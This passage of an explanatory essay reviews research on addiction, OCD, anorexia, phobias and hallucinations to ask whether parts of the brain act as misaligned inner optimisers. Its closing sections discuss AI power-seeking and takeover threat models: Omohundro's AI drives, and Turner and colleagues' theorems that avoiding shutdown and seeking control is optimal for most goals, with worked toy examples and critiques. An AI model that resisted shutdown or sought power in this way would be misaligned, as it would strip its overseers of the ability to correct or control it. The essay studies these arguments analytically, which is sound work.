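Addiction has a more precise theory. In 2004 David Redish, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, proposed that addictive drugs exploit the reward prediction error. Drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine directly, so Redish suggested that, unlike food, they add an error signal that no prediction can cancel. In simplified form:

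δ = the larger of (r − V + D) and D

Here r and V are the reward and its learned value, as before, and D is the dopamine surge that the drug produces chemically. The error is always at least D. If D is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, each use raises the learned value by at least 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, however high it already is.

The table compares the learned value of food and of a drug, if both provide an ordinary reward of 1.

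| Times consumed | Learned value of food | Learned value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 117 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The value grows for ever because of the minimum. If the drug just added 0.2 to each error, V would level off at 1.2, because a high enough prediction would cancel the surge.

This would be a runaway process, since taking the drug raises its learned value, and a higher value leads to taking it again. It doesn't need an inner optimiser. A daemon pursues something other than what its training rewarded, whereas the person in Redish's model pursues exactly what she learned to value through dopamine. She is therefore aligned relative to her lifetime learning, and the fault lies in the dopamine teaching signal, which the drug has corrupted.

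The model predicts that an effect called blocking should not occur with drugs. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts food, and a light then starts to appear along with the tone, the rat learns little about the light because there is no error left to learn from. With a drug instead of food, there should always be some error left, so the rat should learn about the light too. With the numbers above, the light would gain at least 0.02 in value each time it appeared with the tone, and would reach a value of 1 within 50 pairings.

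Leigh Panlilio, Eric Thorndike and Charles Schindler tested this in 2007. They taught rats to associate one stimulus with cocaine, then added a second stimulus. These rats learned much less about the second stimulus than rats that hadn't already learned to associate a stimulus with cocaine. This is ordinary blocking, which shouldn't happen if cocaine always produces a prediction error.

In 2010 Katherine Marks and colleagues also found evidence against Redish's model. They trained rats on two levers that each delivered a large dose of cocaine, then reduced the dose on one. According to the model, the smaller dose should still have raised the value of its lever. Instead, the rats came to prefer the other lever, so they had evidently learned that the reward was smaller than they expected. Drugs may still distort prediction errors in some animals, since Adi Jaffe and colleagues reported in 2014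 that blocking failed with nicotine in the rats that were keenest on it. But the idea that drugs produce an error that learning can never cancel seems to be wrong as a general account of addiction.

Some of cocaine's apparent value may also be an illusion. Researchers often measure how much an animal values something by requiring more work for each successive reward until the animal gives up. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* reports that rats worked far less for cocaine when the experimenters added a 10-minute break after each reward. The break hardly affected how much they worked for sweetened water, and with it they gave up at about the same point for both. Cocaine is a stimulant, and without the breaks it had been making the rats press the lever more.

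### Do people with addictions plan like optimisers?

People with addictions can be very resourceful in getting drugs, which is one of the best reasons to suspect an optimiser. Animal experiments suggest that this resourcefulness is real. In 2018 Bryan Singer, Terry Robinson and colleagues made rats solve a new puzzle every day to get cocaine, so they couldn't rely on a fixed routine. The rats still developed signs of addiction, such as continuing to seek the drug when it had unpleasant consequences, so habit can't be the whole explanation.

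Other results suggest the opposite. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, rats that had received cocaine pressed a lever more when a cue for reward appeared, while untreated rats didn't. Cocaine also made the rats' behaviour more habitual. *The selective D3Receptor antagonist VK4-116 reverses loss of insight* tested whether rats could combine two facts. The rats learned that cue A came before cue B, and later that B led to a reward. A rat that combines these facts will expect a reward after A. Rats that had given themselves cocaine were worse at this than rats that had worked for sugar, even after four weeks without the drug. A daemon that needed to plan would be impairing its own ability to do so by driving cocaine use.

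Both sets of results can be true. A rat might be worse at planning in general and still plan well enough to get cocaine. But in that case the planning seems to come from the same system the rat uses to get anything else, combined with a strong desire for the drug.

Addiction also resists correction less than people often assume. In the early 1970s Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin or other opiates in Vietnam. Only about 5% of them became addicted again in their first 10 months at home, and about 12% within three years. These men weren't typical. Many had started using drugs only because of where they were, and patients in treatment programmes relapse much more often. But heroin was available in the United States, so a learned optimiser for heroin should have kept looking for it, whereas a response to particular places and people should have weakened once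 the men went home.

### Compulsions and weak planning

People who are more compulsive tend to plan less, even though compulsions look like the behaviour of a single-minded planner. In 2016 Claire Gillan and colleagues gave almost 2,000 people the two-step task online to measure how much they planned. In the larger part of the study, 1,413 participants also answered questionnaires about nine kinds of psychiatric symptoms. The answers fell into three broad groups, one of which combined compulsive behaviour with intrusive thoughts and included symptoms of OCD, eating disorders and alcohol addiction. People who scored higher on this group of symptoms relied less on planning, while anxiety and depression had no such connection with planning.

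This is roughly the opposite of what the daemon hypothesis predicts. If compulsive people had an unusually powerful optimiser in their brains, we might expect them to be better at finding routes to a goal, or at least no worse.

Gillan and colleagues had found something similar in patients with OCD in 2014. They taught people with and without OCD to press a pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to one wrist or the other. After a lot of practice, the researchers disconnected the equipment from one wrist in plain view. The patients were more likely than the others to keep pressing the pedal for the wrist that was now safe. If the pressing had been goal-directed, it should have stopped, because it no longer achieved anything.

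Later research has supported the connection with compulsivity but raised doubts about what it means. In 2020 Gillan and colleagues tested 285 patients with OCD, an anxiety disorder or both. Weaker planning was associated with greater compulsivity, but not with a diagnosis of OCD. In the same year Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare showed that people given better instructions for the two-step task planned almost all the time. Some apparent habits on this task may therefore come from misunderstanding it. Edward Patzelt and colleagues had also found that larger rewards led people to plan more, whatever their symptoms, so compulsive people may differ partly in how much effort they choose to make.

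Studies that directly tested whether people with OCD form habits more easily have had mixed results. In 2024 Paula Banca and colleagues had patients and healthy people practise sequences of finger movements on a phone every day for a month. Both groups learned equally well, and the sequences became equally automatic. When a different sequence started to earn a larger reward, both groups switched to it. But when the alternative's only advantage was that it took less effort, the patients tended to stick with the familiar sequence. Some of them also practised more than they had to and said that it relieved their symptoms. People with OCD may find familiar actions comforting and still be able to stop them.

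A defender of the daemon account could point out that these tasks involve money, shocks and finger movements. An optimiser for avoiding contamination might plan very well about contamination and not about anything else. Some people with OCD do carefully arrange their lives around what they fear, and persuade relatives to help. If the defender is right, the results don't count against the hypothesis, but it also loses its only laboratory test so far. A new test would need a version of the two-step task in which the outcomes mattered to the patient's obsession.

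Treatment provides a more relevant test. In exposure and response prevention, patients face something they fear, such as a door handle, without carrying out their usual ritual. If a daemon were causing the rituals, it should look for another way to reach its goal, and some patients do replace a visible ritual with a silent one. But when patients manage to stop both kinds, the fear and the urge usually weaken. The treatment doesn't work for everyone, but when it does, OCD behaves more like the itch-scratch loop than like an optimiser.

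### Symptoms that sustain one another

The psychologist Denny Borsboom developed the idea of a self-sustaining loop into a general theory in 2017. He proposed that in many mental disorders the symptoms cause one another. Someone who worries sleeps badly, is tired the next day, falls behind at work and then has more to worry about. If the connections are strong enough, the symptoms can continue long after the event that started them. This differs from the usual view that an underlying disease causes the symptoms, as a lung infection causes a cough.

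Suppose, for example, that there are four symptoms. Each is present next week if the number of other symptoms present this week, multiplied by the strength of the connections between them, plus any outside stress, is at least 1. A stress of 1 switches on all four symptoms and then ends.

| | Connections of 0.2 | Connections of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for each symptom from the other three | 0.6 | 1.2 |
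| After the stress ends | all four disappear | all four continue |
| If treatment then holds one symptom off | nothing left to treat | the other three get 0.8 each, and disappear |

In the person with strong connections, the disorder resists correction, in that removing its original cause has no effect. But the disorder has no goal, and blocking a single symptom can end it.

Anorexia probably includes loops of this kind. During the Second World War, Ancel Keys and colleagues put healthy male volunteers on a diet that left them half-starved. Many became anxious and withdrawn, thought about food constantly and developed rituals around meals. Starvation can therefore cause some of the symptoms that make it harder to eat normally. But Borsboom's theory is difficult to test in general, because most studies only measure which symptoms occur together, and symptoms can occur together because they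 share a cause.

### Evolved mechanisms that misfire

Some of these behaviours may come from mechanisms that evolved for other circumstances. In the 1960s Aryeh Routtenberg and Alexander Kuznesof found that rats with restricted feeding times and a running wheel ran more and more, ate too little and could die, while rats with the same feeding times and no wheel adapted. Rats don't worry about their body shape, so this behaviour can arise without a wish to be thin. In 2003 the psychologist Shan Guisinger suggested that restlessness and indifference to hunger once helped people to leave places where food had run out, and that weight loss can still trigger this response in genetically prone people. This would fit the metabolic findings and explain why some patients in Hong Kong had no fear of fatness. But nobody has shown that the response was useful to our ancestors, and the theory doesn't explain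 why so many patients do care about being thin.

Henry Szechtman and Erik Woody proposed a similar explanation of OCD in 2004. People have to guard against dangers that they can't see, such as infection. Washing produces no visible sign that the danger has gone, so the brain has to generate a feeling that the person has done enough. They suggested that in OCD this feeling doesn't arrive, so the person washes again. On this theory, the person has a normal goal but can't tell when she has achieved it.

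### What only a daemon would predict

Several of these explanations may be right, for different patients or at different stages of an illness. The daemon account is worth adding to them only if it predicts something they don't.

| Explanation | If the usual behaviour becomes impossible | If the outcome stops being valuable | If a treatment would change what the person wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daemon | finds another route, even an untried one | stops | avoids the treatment in advance |
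| Habit | tries again when the cue returns | continues | no particular resistance |
| Symptoms that sustain one another | may fade, if this breaks a loop | continues while the loop lasts | no particular resistance |
| Evolved mechanism misfiring | continues while the trigger is present | continues | no particular resistance |

The last column is the most distinctive. A system that plans for a goal has a reason to protect that goal, because if the goal changes, the system will stop pursuing the original one. There is some evidence of this in anorexia. When Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed young patients in the early 2000s, some described the illness as part of who they were, and one said her personality would be different without it. People with OCD more often describe their symptoms as a nuisance they would be glad to lose.

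Even so, a wish to keep the illness doesn't show which part of the brain the wish belongs to. Byrnes wanted to protect his goal of improving the world, and nobody would call that a takeover. A whole person who valued thinness above nearly everything else would also pursue it flexibly and refuse treatment that threatened it. She would be one planner with harmful values, which is how the patients in Muratore's experiment appeared to make their choices.

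To show that a part had gained control, researchers would have to find two planners in one brain that ranked the same options differently. Judging by the experiment on the network that played Sokoban, they would need to identify activity that represented a plan to avoid a meal or obtain a drug, change it, and see the person take a different route to the same end. They would then have to show that another part of the brain had been ranking the same options by a different goal all along. Nobody has done this for any of the three disorders.

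## Are hallucinations a case of the perceptual system overruling the rest of the brain?

If the visual system imposed its own output on a person, the result would presumably look like a hallucination. She would see something that wasn't there and couldn't make it disappear at will. Hallucinations are easiest to interpret in people who have lost some of their sight but are otherwise well, because they have no other illness that could explain what they see.

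### Seeing things after losing sight

In 1760 the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet described the visions of his 89-year-old grandfather, Charles Lullin. After cataract surgery, Lullin began to see men, women, birds and buildings that he knew weren't real. Doctors now use the name Charles Bonnet syndrome for hallucinations in people who have poor sight but no psychiatric illness or dementia. *Beyond Hyperexcitability* (Altieri and Battaglini, 2026), a review of the research, reports that the syndrome affects about 10% of eye patients and about 20% of people with significant visual impairment.

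Christoph, Boden and colleagues (2024), in *Epidemiology and phenomenology of the Charles Bonnet syndrome in low-vision patients*, interviewed 50 people with poor sight and found 13 who had hallucinations. Eight of the 13 saw animals or animal-like creatures, and six mentioned cats. The images usually lasted only seconds, and all 13 saw them only with their eyes open. Six didn't realise at first that the images were unreal, which is understandable when an image is of something as ordinary as a cat.

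People who hallucinate a cat can find out that it isn't real by reaching for it or asking someone else. They may keep seeing cats after that, but they no longer believe the cats are real. The visual system determines what they see, but not what they conclude or do. Some people can end a hallucination by blinking, looking straight at it or turning on a light.

People with Anton syndrome, a rare result of damage to the visual cortex, are blind but insist that they can see. So someone can have a false belief about what is in front of them without their visual system producing false images.

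### How a network can start to produce images

Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013), in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, showed how hallucinations could arise without anything in the brain aiming to produce them. They used a deep Boltzmann machine, an artificial network that learns to generate images like those in its training set. The bottom layer holds the image, and signals pass both up and down between it and three higher layers. Each unit in the higher layers switches on at random, with a probability of:

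p = 1/(1 + e^−(x + b))

Here x is the total input from other units, and b is the unit's own excitability. One version of the network learned from 60,000 handwritten digits and another from 60,000 pictures of simple shapes. The researchers then fixed the connections and let each unit adjust only its excitability:

change in b = η × (usual activity − current activity)

The constant η sets the speed of adjustment. Real neurons make similar adjustments over hours or days, which keeps their firing rates fairly stable.

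To see what this rule does, take a single unit with an excitability of −3 that normally receives an input of 2. It is on 27% of the time. If blindness removes its input, its activity falls to 5%, and the rule starts to raise its excitability. With η at 0.1, the adjustment goes like this:

| Excitability | Time switched on with no input | Next change in excitability |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | +0.022 |
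| −2 | 12% | +0.015 |
| −1 | 27% | 0 |

The unit ends up as active as it was before, but without any input. In the full network, units also excite one another, so a few active units can set off others. Their connections still reflect what the network learned, so the units that switch on together tend to be those that represent a particular digit.

When Reichert and colleagues gave the network blank images, its activity dropped and its units started becoming more excitable, but nothing else happened for a while. Then recognisable digits suddenly appeared in the activity of the higher layers, and the network's overall activity returned to normal. The digits varied from one run to the next. Patients who lose their sight abruptly also tend to go hours or days before their first hallucination.

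The same adjustment is useful when the damage is milder. When the researchers blackened 65% of the pixels in each image, the network at first misidentified many of the images. After its units adapted, it did almost as well as it had with intact images. Hallucinations could therefore be a side effect of a mechanism that normally helps people see with failing eyes.

This process doesn't require a goal. Each unit responds to the difference between its current and usual activity, much as a thermostat responds to temperature. No unit has information about which digit is appearing, and no part of the network compares a 3 with a 7 to decide which would be better to display.

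In the model, a hallucination restores normal activity, which removes the reason for the units to become more excitable. The process therefore doesn't run away like the itch-scratch loop.

### Does this happen in patients?

The model reproduces several other features of the syndrome. Some patients hallucinate only in the damaged part of their visual field. When the researchers blanked the top half of the images, the network produced shapes only in that half, mostly small ones that fitted the space. Magnetic stimulation that suppressed early visual areas stopped one patient's hallucinations temporarily. Switching off the lowest of the network's three higher layers also stopped the network's hallucinations. People with healthy eyes can also hallucinate if they lose visual input. *A neuroplastic deafferentation hypothesis for bipolar disorder* describes an experiment in which 13 sighted people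 wore blindfolds for five days. Ten had visual hallucinations, and most of these began within a day.

Direct measurements of excitability give less clear support. *Visual cortical activity in Charles Bonnet syndrome* (daSilva Morgan, Collerton and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 patients with 18 people who had similar eyesight but no hallucinations. The researchers applied magnetic pulses to the back of the head to make people see flashes of light. A more excitable visual cortex should need weaker pulses. The patients needed a median of 73% of the machine's maximum output and the others needed 78%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Among the patients, however, those who needed weaker pulses had more severe hallucinations.

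When the patients moved their eyes across a checkerboard, their visual areas also responded less than those of controls. daSilva Morgan and colleagues suggest that these areas were already constantly active, which left less room for a response. But they didn't fully measure the participants' peripheral vision, so the patients may have seen less of the checkerboard. *Neurochemistry and functional connectivity in the brain* (2024) found no difference between patients and controls in visual cortex levels of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. With only six people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference.

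The model also doesn't explain why hallucinations in daSilva Morgan's study group began anywhere from immediately to 19 years after sight loss, or why most people who lose their sight never have them. Altieri and Battaglini conclude that losing visual input is necessary for the syndrome but not sufficient, and that communication between visual areas and the rest of the brain probably matters too. Reichert and colleagues suggest that people may differ in how far their neurons can adapt. These are good reasons to think the model is incomplete, but none suggests that the visual system is trying to achieve anything.

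### Hearing tones that nobody played

People with psychosis often find it harder than people with Charles Bonnet syndrome to recognise that their hallucinations aren't real. They may also hallucinate without any loss of hearing or sight. An influential theory is that their brains give too much weight to what they expect and too little to what their senses detect. The theory fits the broader framework of predictive coding, but it could be true even if predictive coding is wrong about how visual cortex works.

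The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that makes people hear tones that aren't there. *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* (2026) traces the method to work by Ellson in the 1940s. In 2017 Albert Powers, Christoph Mathys and Philip Corlett used it with four groups of about 15 people:

| | Hears voices | Doesn't hear voices |
|---|---|---|
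| Has a psychotic illness | patients with voices | patients without voices |
| Has no psychotic illness | mostly self-described psychics | healthy controls |

*Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes the procedure, in which participants repeatedly saw a checkerboard together with a tone so faint that they could only sometimes hear it. After each trial they pressed a button to indicate whether they had heard the tone, and held the button down longer if they were more confident. As the experiment went on, more and more of the 360 trials had no tone.

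People in all the groups sometimes said they were confident they had heard a tone when none had played. Those who heard voices in daily life did this much more often, whether or not they had a psychotic illness.

To explain the difference, the researchers fitted a model in which each person learns how strongly the checkerboard predicts the tone, and combines this expectation with the evidence from her ears. In simplified form:

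perceived chance of a tone = (ν × expectation + evidence) / (ν + 1)

The weight ν measures how much the expectation counts compared with the evidence. Suppose the checkerboard makes someone 80% sure of a tone, but she would be only 10% sure from her hearing alone. Combining the two makes her 45% sure if the weight is 1 and about 63% sure if it is 3. With a weight of 3, she would usually report a tone on a silent trial.

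The fitted weight was higher in both groups that heard voices. The two groups with psychosis adjusted their beliefs less than the other groups did as the link between checkerboard and tone became unreliable. Hearing things and failing to revise beliefs may therefore be separate problems, which could help explain why some people who hear voices don't need treatment.

### Is expectation really the cause?

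Later studies have mostly found the same pattern. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (2022) reports that people at high risk of psychosis also hear tones that were not played more often. According to *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026), conditioning experiments have given consistent results in several samples. But it also describes studies in which people prone to hallucinations were no more sensitive than others to expectations the experimenter had created. They seemed instead to have a general expectation of hearing speech in noise.

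The weight ν is also ambiguous because it is a ratio, so it rises equally whether someone relies more on her expectations or trusts her hearing less. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* (2018) discusses both possibilities and points out that silence is evidence too. Someone who gives this evidence too little weight will hear voices even if her expectations are ordinary.

*Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* (2025) raises a more serious problem. In its model, a strong expectation is one that changes slowly when evidence contradicts it, but versions of the model with slow learning failed the paper's tests. Patients with hallucinations also report too many sounds in experiments where the chance of a sound stays at 50%. Slow learning can't explain this on its own, because someone who starts out expecting a sound half the time has no wrong expectation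 to correct.

The patients may arrive already expecting too many sounds, but this bias would last only if they also learned slowly. If someone starts with an expectation of 80% when the true figure is 50%, and moves a tenth of the way towards the true figure on each trial, she will be down to 54% after 20 trials. If she moves only a hundredth of the way each time, she will still be at about 75%.

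Some evidence even points the other way. People normally feel their own touch less strongly than someone else's, because the brain predicts it. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (2018) reports that in schizophrenia, people with more severe hallucinations show less of this dampening in the brain's touch areas, as if their predictions were too weak. *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* (2020) describes a related theory, in which a hallucinated voice is the person's own inner speech and seems to come from someone else because the brain fails to predict it properly. The evidence for this theory is also inconsistent.

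Overweighted expectations probably contribute to some hallucinations, but the experiments don't establish them as the general cause. A large ν means that the brain gives more weight to expectations relative to sensory evidence. It doesn't make the brain favour a percept because of what that percept would achieve.

### Voices that give orders

Some hallucinated voices tell people what to do, and these can seriously affect behaviour. Such a voice may seem to have its own personality and plans, so it looks more like a separate optimiser than a silent, hallucinated cat does.

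In 2014, Max Birchwood and colleagues published a trial of 197 people who heard voices giving them harmful orders and had recently acted on those orders. Half received a form of cognitive therapy that questioned the voice's power, for example by asking what had actually happened when they disobeyed. Among participants who stayed in contact with the researchers, 28% of those who had the therapy fully complied with a voice during the 18-month trial, compared with 46% of those who had only their usual treatment. The therapy didn't make the voices noticeably less frequent.

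People who obey a voice seem to do so largely because of what they believe about it, such as that it will punish them if they refuse. The voice doesn't gain direct control of their actions. If voices are inner speech, the hearer's own language system can explain why they are articulate and respond to events, without a second planner. To show that a voice was pursuing an end, we would need evidence that it changed its orders to get round the hearer's resistance, and that this planning was separate from the hearer's own.

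### Expectations that resist evidence

An expectation that changes what someone experiences might also prevent that experience from correcting it. In 2021 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander proposed that this happens in phobias. He called such an expectation a "trapped prior", where "prior" is the statistical term for what someone believes before seeing new evidence. For example, someone with a strong fear of dogs meets a friendly one and is terrified. She remembers it as another bad experience with a dog, and her fear grows.

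Suppose she is 90% sure that dogs in general are dangerous. If she is right, 80% of meetings with dogs go badly, and if she is wrong, 20% do. Before each meeting, she therefore puts the chance that it will go badly at 74%. A dog now runs up to her in a way that is twice as likely for a friendly dog as for an aggressive one. She should lower her estimate to 59%.

So far she has made no mistake. But if she records the meeting as definitely bad and treats it as new evidence about dogs, she counts her original belief twice. The meeting seemed bad only because she already thought dogs were dangerous. The table shows what happens if she meets several dogs that behave the same way.

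| Meetings so far | Belief that dogs are dangerous, updated correctly | Belief if she counts each meeting as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 86% | 97% |
| 2 | 80% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 73% | 99.8% |

The same friendly behaviour reduces her fear in one column and increases it in the other. The example also shows why a gentler start might help. If she first meets a puppy whose behaviour is ten times as likely for a friendly dog as for an unfriendly one, her estimate of the chance that the meeting is bad falls to 22%. She therefore records it as good, and her general belief drops to 69%. If the first dog then runs up to her again, she puts the chance of a bad meeting at 44% and records that meeting as good too.

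Critics of Alexander's essay pointed out that correct Bayesian reasoning never does this, because it keeps a judgement about one dog separate from a belief about dogs in general. The theory therefore needs an explanation for the error. Drawing on work by Omer Van den Bergh and colleagues, Alexander suggests that the brain takes in less detail when an experience is unbearable, so the expectation fills in more.

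Some clinical evidence is consistent with parts of this. In 2012 Michael Vasey and colleagues had people who feared spiders approach live tarantulas and then estimate their size. The more afraid they were, the larger they said the spiders had been. As with wishful seeing, the bias could be in memory or reporting rather than perception, but any of these would be enough to distort what someone learns. Gradual exposure is also an effective treatment for phobias.

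Alexander's claim that sudden, intense exposure doesn't work is less convincing. In 1971 Isaac Marks and colleagues compared it with a gradual method and found that it worked at least as well. In 1989 Lars-Göran Öst reported that 18 of 20 patients with specific phobias were much better or fully recovered about four years after a single session of around two hours. His method went step by step, but it moved far faster than should be possible if the patients' expectations were truly trapped. Alexander also applied the idea to politics, where people sometimes seem to become more certain after reading evidence against their views. In three large experiments by Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, people generally moved slightly towards the evidence.

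Researchers don't seem to have tested the most important link. To show that a fear is trapped, they would have to measure how threatening a harmless encounter seemed to someone, and then show that this distorted experience, not the unpleasantness of panicking, made the person more afraid next time.

If the loop exists, it is a runaway process in the full sense, unlike the adjustment in Reichert's network, because the fear produces the experiences that strengthen it. Conditioned hallucinations could work the same way if people treated the tones they imagined as further evidence that the checkerboard predicts a tone, but the experiments described here don't show that they do.

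A phobia also comes closer than any of the hallucinations to the flexible pursuit of an end, since someone who is afraid of dogs will find a new route to work if a neighbour gets one. But, as with the fear of flying, this takes only the person's ordinary ability to plan. People with phobias don't usually protect the fear itself. They often dread exposure treatment, but usually because it means facing what they fear, and many would be delighted to wake up without the phobia.

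## Why do parts of the brain not take over the whole?

Neither psychological disorders nor hallucinations provide a clear case of one part of a brain gaining control of the rest. This is surprising if learning often produces optimisers inside brains. Adam Scholl raised this puzzle in the discussion of *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*. He suspected that people regularly have inner alignment failures in their own brains, but he would have expected these to cause far more mayhem than he observed.

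Scholl could imagine brains in which learned optimisers always became lethal once they were powerful enough, or left the organism pursuing goals unrecognisably different from those that shaped it. He saw neither outcome, so he wondered whether brains have a mechanism that keeps their parts aligned.

One possible answer is that the brain has no rival optimisers to restrain, since even the prefrontal cortex, the best candidate for a learned optimiser, may not be one. Another is that natural selection removed the worst designs. If a rare gene variant made parts of the brain conflict so badly that 1% of carriers died before having children, it would be only about 37% as common after 100 generations (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). But selection is much weaker against conflicts that begin after people have had children, or that depend on something new, such as purified drugs.

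### Would anyone notice a takeover?

Abram Demski questioned why Scholl expected a failure of inner alignment to look dysfunctional. Some things, such as staying alive and having money, are useful for almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. If part of someone's brain gained control of her and its only goal was to collect stamps, she would still have to eat, keep her job and avoid making enemies, so other people would just see a keen stamp collector. Demski thought that inner alignment failures in the brain might partly consist of people having more varied ultimate goals than their genes can explain.

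Daniel Kokotajlo compared the brain to a state. Russia went through a revolution, a civil war, purges and coups, but it still tried to expand its influence abroad and resist invasion. Likewise, a person might behave much the same whichever part of her brain was in charge.

These replies explain why a completed takeover might be hard to see, but not why we see no fighting beforehand. The Russian Civil War killed millions of people, and observers could notice it without studying Russian foreign policy. Demski's reply also makes the hypothesis difficult to test. We would expect a well-run takeover to produce a person with unusual goals and an otherwise normal life, but we would expect the same if her only planner had learned to value stamps.

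### Why control helps with most goals

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to protect themselves, acquire resources and prevent changes to their goals, unless something counteracted these tendencies. The argument doesn't depend on what the system is made of, so it could apply to part of a brain.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version of this claim. In a small example, an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a room that it can never leave, while the right path leads to a hall from which it can enter any one of three other rooms and stay there. Its goal is a list of rewards, one for each room, and it cares only about the long run. Four different rewards can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways. The best room is on the left in 6 of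 these and on the right in 18, so going right is the better choice for three-quarters of the possible goals.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as the best result it can achieve, averaged over a range of goals. Suppose the left path leads to one room and the right path leads to three. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best available reward averages 0.5 on the left and 0.75 on the right, so the right path gives the agent more power. Shutting an agent down is like putting it in the room on the left, since it then has no further choices. The theorem by Turner and colleagues implies that in many environments, avoiding shutdown is best under at least half of the ways of arranging any set of rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the figure to at least three-quarters for one of their toy environments.

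The theorem applies only to agents that act optimally in a world with a finite number of possible states. If an agent cares only about its next step, the hall is no more likely than the left-hand room to have the higher reward, so the preference for going right disappears. The theorem also counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but natural selection and learning don't produce goals at random. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others, which is what a takeover inside a brain would involve.

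Philosophers also disagree about how much the argument establishes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that none of the argument's leading defences, including the theorems, supports a claim strong enough to justify the fear that AI will disempower humanity. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the argument but points out that we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. In a brain, for example, influence over the eyes would serve different goals than influence over memory. Tarsney thinks the argument predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, presumably because an agent that controls everything can pursue any goal.

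A part of the brain could benefit from seeking control only if it had a goal that control could advance, usually one about the outside world. It would also need a model of the system it belongs to, an output that could change what controls that system, and a time horizon long enough for the effort to advance its goal.

### Does the visual stream meet these conditions?

In the settling models, visual cortex has something like a goal, but the goal is only to fit an interpretation to the light that has already reached the eyes. Shutting the eyes would make the input easy to predict, as in the dark room problem, but the models don't compare having the eyes open with having them shut.

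A model of the whole system is even harder to find. Visual cortex represents a great deal about the world, including the person's own hands. To plan a takeover, it would also need information about which brain areas determine where the person walks, and what would change their output. Researchers haven't reported such information in visual cortex, though they have had little reason to look for it.

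The visual stream comes closest to meeting the condition about output. It helps move the eyes, and its output influences most of what a sighted person does. If it falsely showed her a tiger behind every door except one, it could steer her almost anywhere until she stopped believing what she saw. A lack of influence therefore can't explain why vision doesn't take over. The better explanation is that the visual system doesn't select its output for the effects it will have.

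Perceptual areas also have too short a horizon to favour a takeover. Suppose an area gains 1 unit of what it pursues from each look by cooperating, and would gain 2 if it had complete control of the eyes. Getting control takes 10 looks, during which it gains nothing. Over N looks, it gains N by cooperating and 2(N − 10) by taking control, so taking control is better only if N is more than 20. At three eye movements a second, that is about seven seconds. A person can easily plan that far ahead, but a system that scores only the next look will never try to take control, because it would gain nothing from that look.

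### Why the prefrontal cortex is different

The prefrontal cortex comes much closer to meeting all these conditions. People rely on it to pursue goals in the outside world over months or years. They also have a useful model of themselves, which is why someone on a diet might ask a friend to hide the biscuits. Signals from the prefrontal cortex affect movement, attention and even early vision.

Parts of the brain don't take over the whole because they seem to lack goals separate from the person's own. When someone considers changing jobs, she compares the options by how much she expects to enjoy the work, miss her colleagues and worry about money. The prefrontal cortex may do much of the comparing, but the values it compares depend on many other parts of her brain, so it hasn't taken over if she decides to change jobs.

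A planner that lost access to these values might not become ruthless. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man who had lost much of the lower middle part of his prefrontal cortex to surgery for a tumour. He still did very well on intelligence tests, but he made disastrous decisions about money and relationships, and could spend hours choosing a restaurant. Damasio later argued that the man could no longer use emotional signals to rank his options. This is only one patient, and other explanations are possible, but the case suggests that intelligence and planning ability don't provide substitute goals when the usual sources of value are cut off.

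Plans can sometimes override very strong drives. Scholl acknowledged that people sometimes choose to die because of their beliefs. In 1981 ten republican prisoners in Northern Ireland died on hunger strike, most after about two months. Their deaths show that hunger doesn't absolutely limit what a learned goal can make someone do. They don't show that one part of each man's brain had overridden the rest, because the strikers treated the cause as their own.

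### What cells have in common

The cells of a brain also have little evolutionary reason to compete with each other. Nearly all the cells in a person descend from one fertilised egg and have almost the same genes. Only eggs and sperm pass those genes on to children, so a neuron would gain no descendants by harming the body.

William Hamilton's rule from 1964 explains why this matters. A gene for helping a relative tends to spread if

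r × b > c

Here b is the number of extra offspring the relative has, c is the number the helper loses, and r measures how closely they are related. Between full siblings r is 0.5, so a gene that makes the helper lose 3 offspring and gives a sibling 4 more won't spread, because 0.5 × 4 is only 2. Between cells in one body r is close to 1, so the same gene would spread. Mature neurons don't divide, so they have no offspring to lose by helping.

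But shared genes don't guarantee shared goals, since even identical twins can have conflicting ones. If a cortical circuit learned a goal, it would learn it from experience. The shared genome can therefore explain why natural selection hasn't favoured neurons that exploit the body, but not why learned optimisers would cooperate.

### When the shared interest fails

Cancer shows what can happen when cells can reproduce. A mutation that makes a cell divide faster is copied into more cells, so selection within the body favours growth even when that growth kills the patient. Because mature neurons don't divide, tumours that start in an adult's brain rarely come from them. Many of these tumours are made of cells that resemble glial cells, which support neurons.

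In 2019 two research groups, one led by Michelle Monje and the other by Frank Winkler and Thomas Kuner, reported that neurons form working synapses with the cells of some gliomas, a type of brain tumour. Signals from the neurons make the tumours grow. A glioma can thus join the brain's circuitry and use its activity, which is closer to a takeover than anything in a healthy brain. But although the tumour takes up more tissue, it doesn't gain control of behaviour, and its cells don't compare plans.

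Most cancers die with the patient, but a few outlive the animal in which they began by spreading to others. Dogs transmit one such tumour by mating, and its cells all descend from a single animal that lived thousands of years ago. Tasmanian devils transmit another by biting each other.

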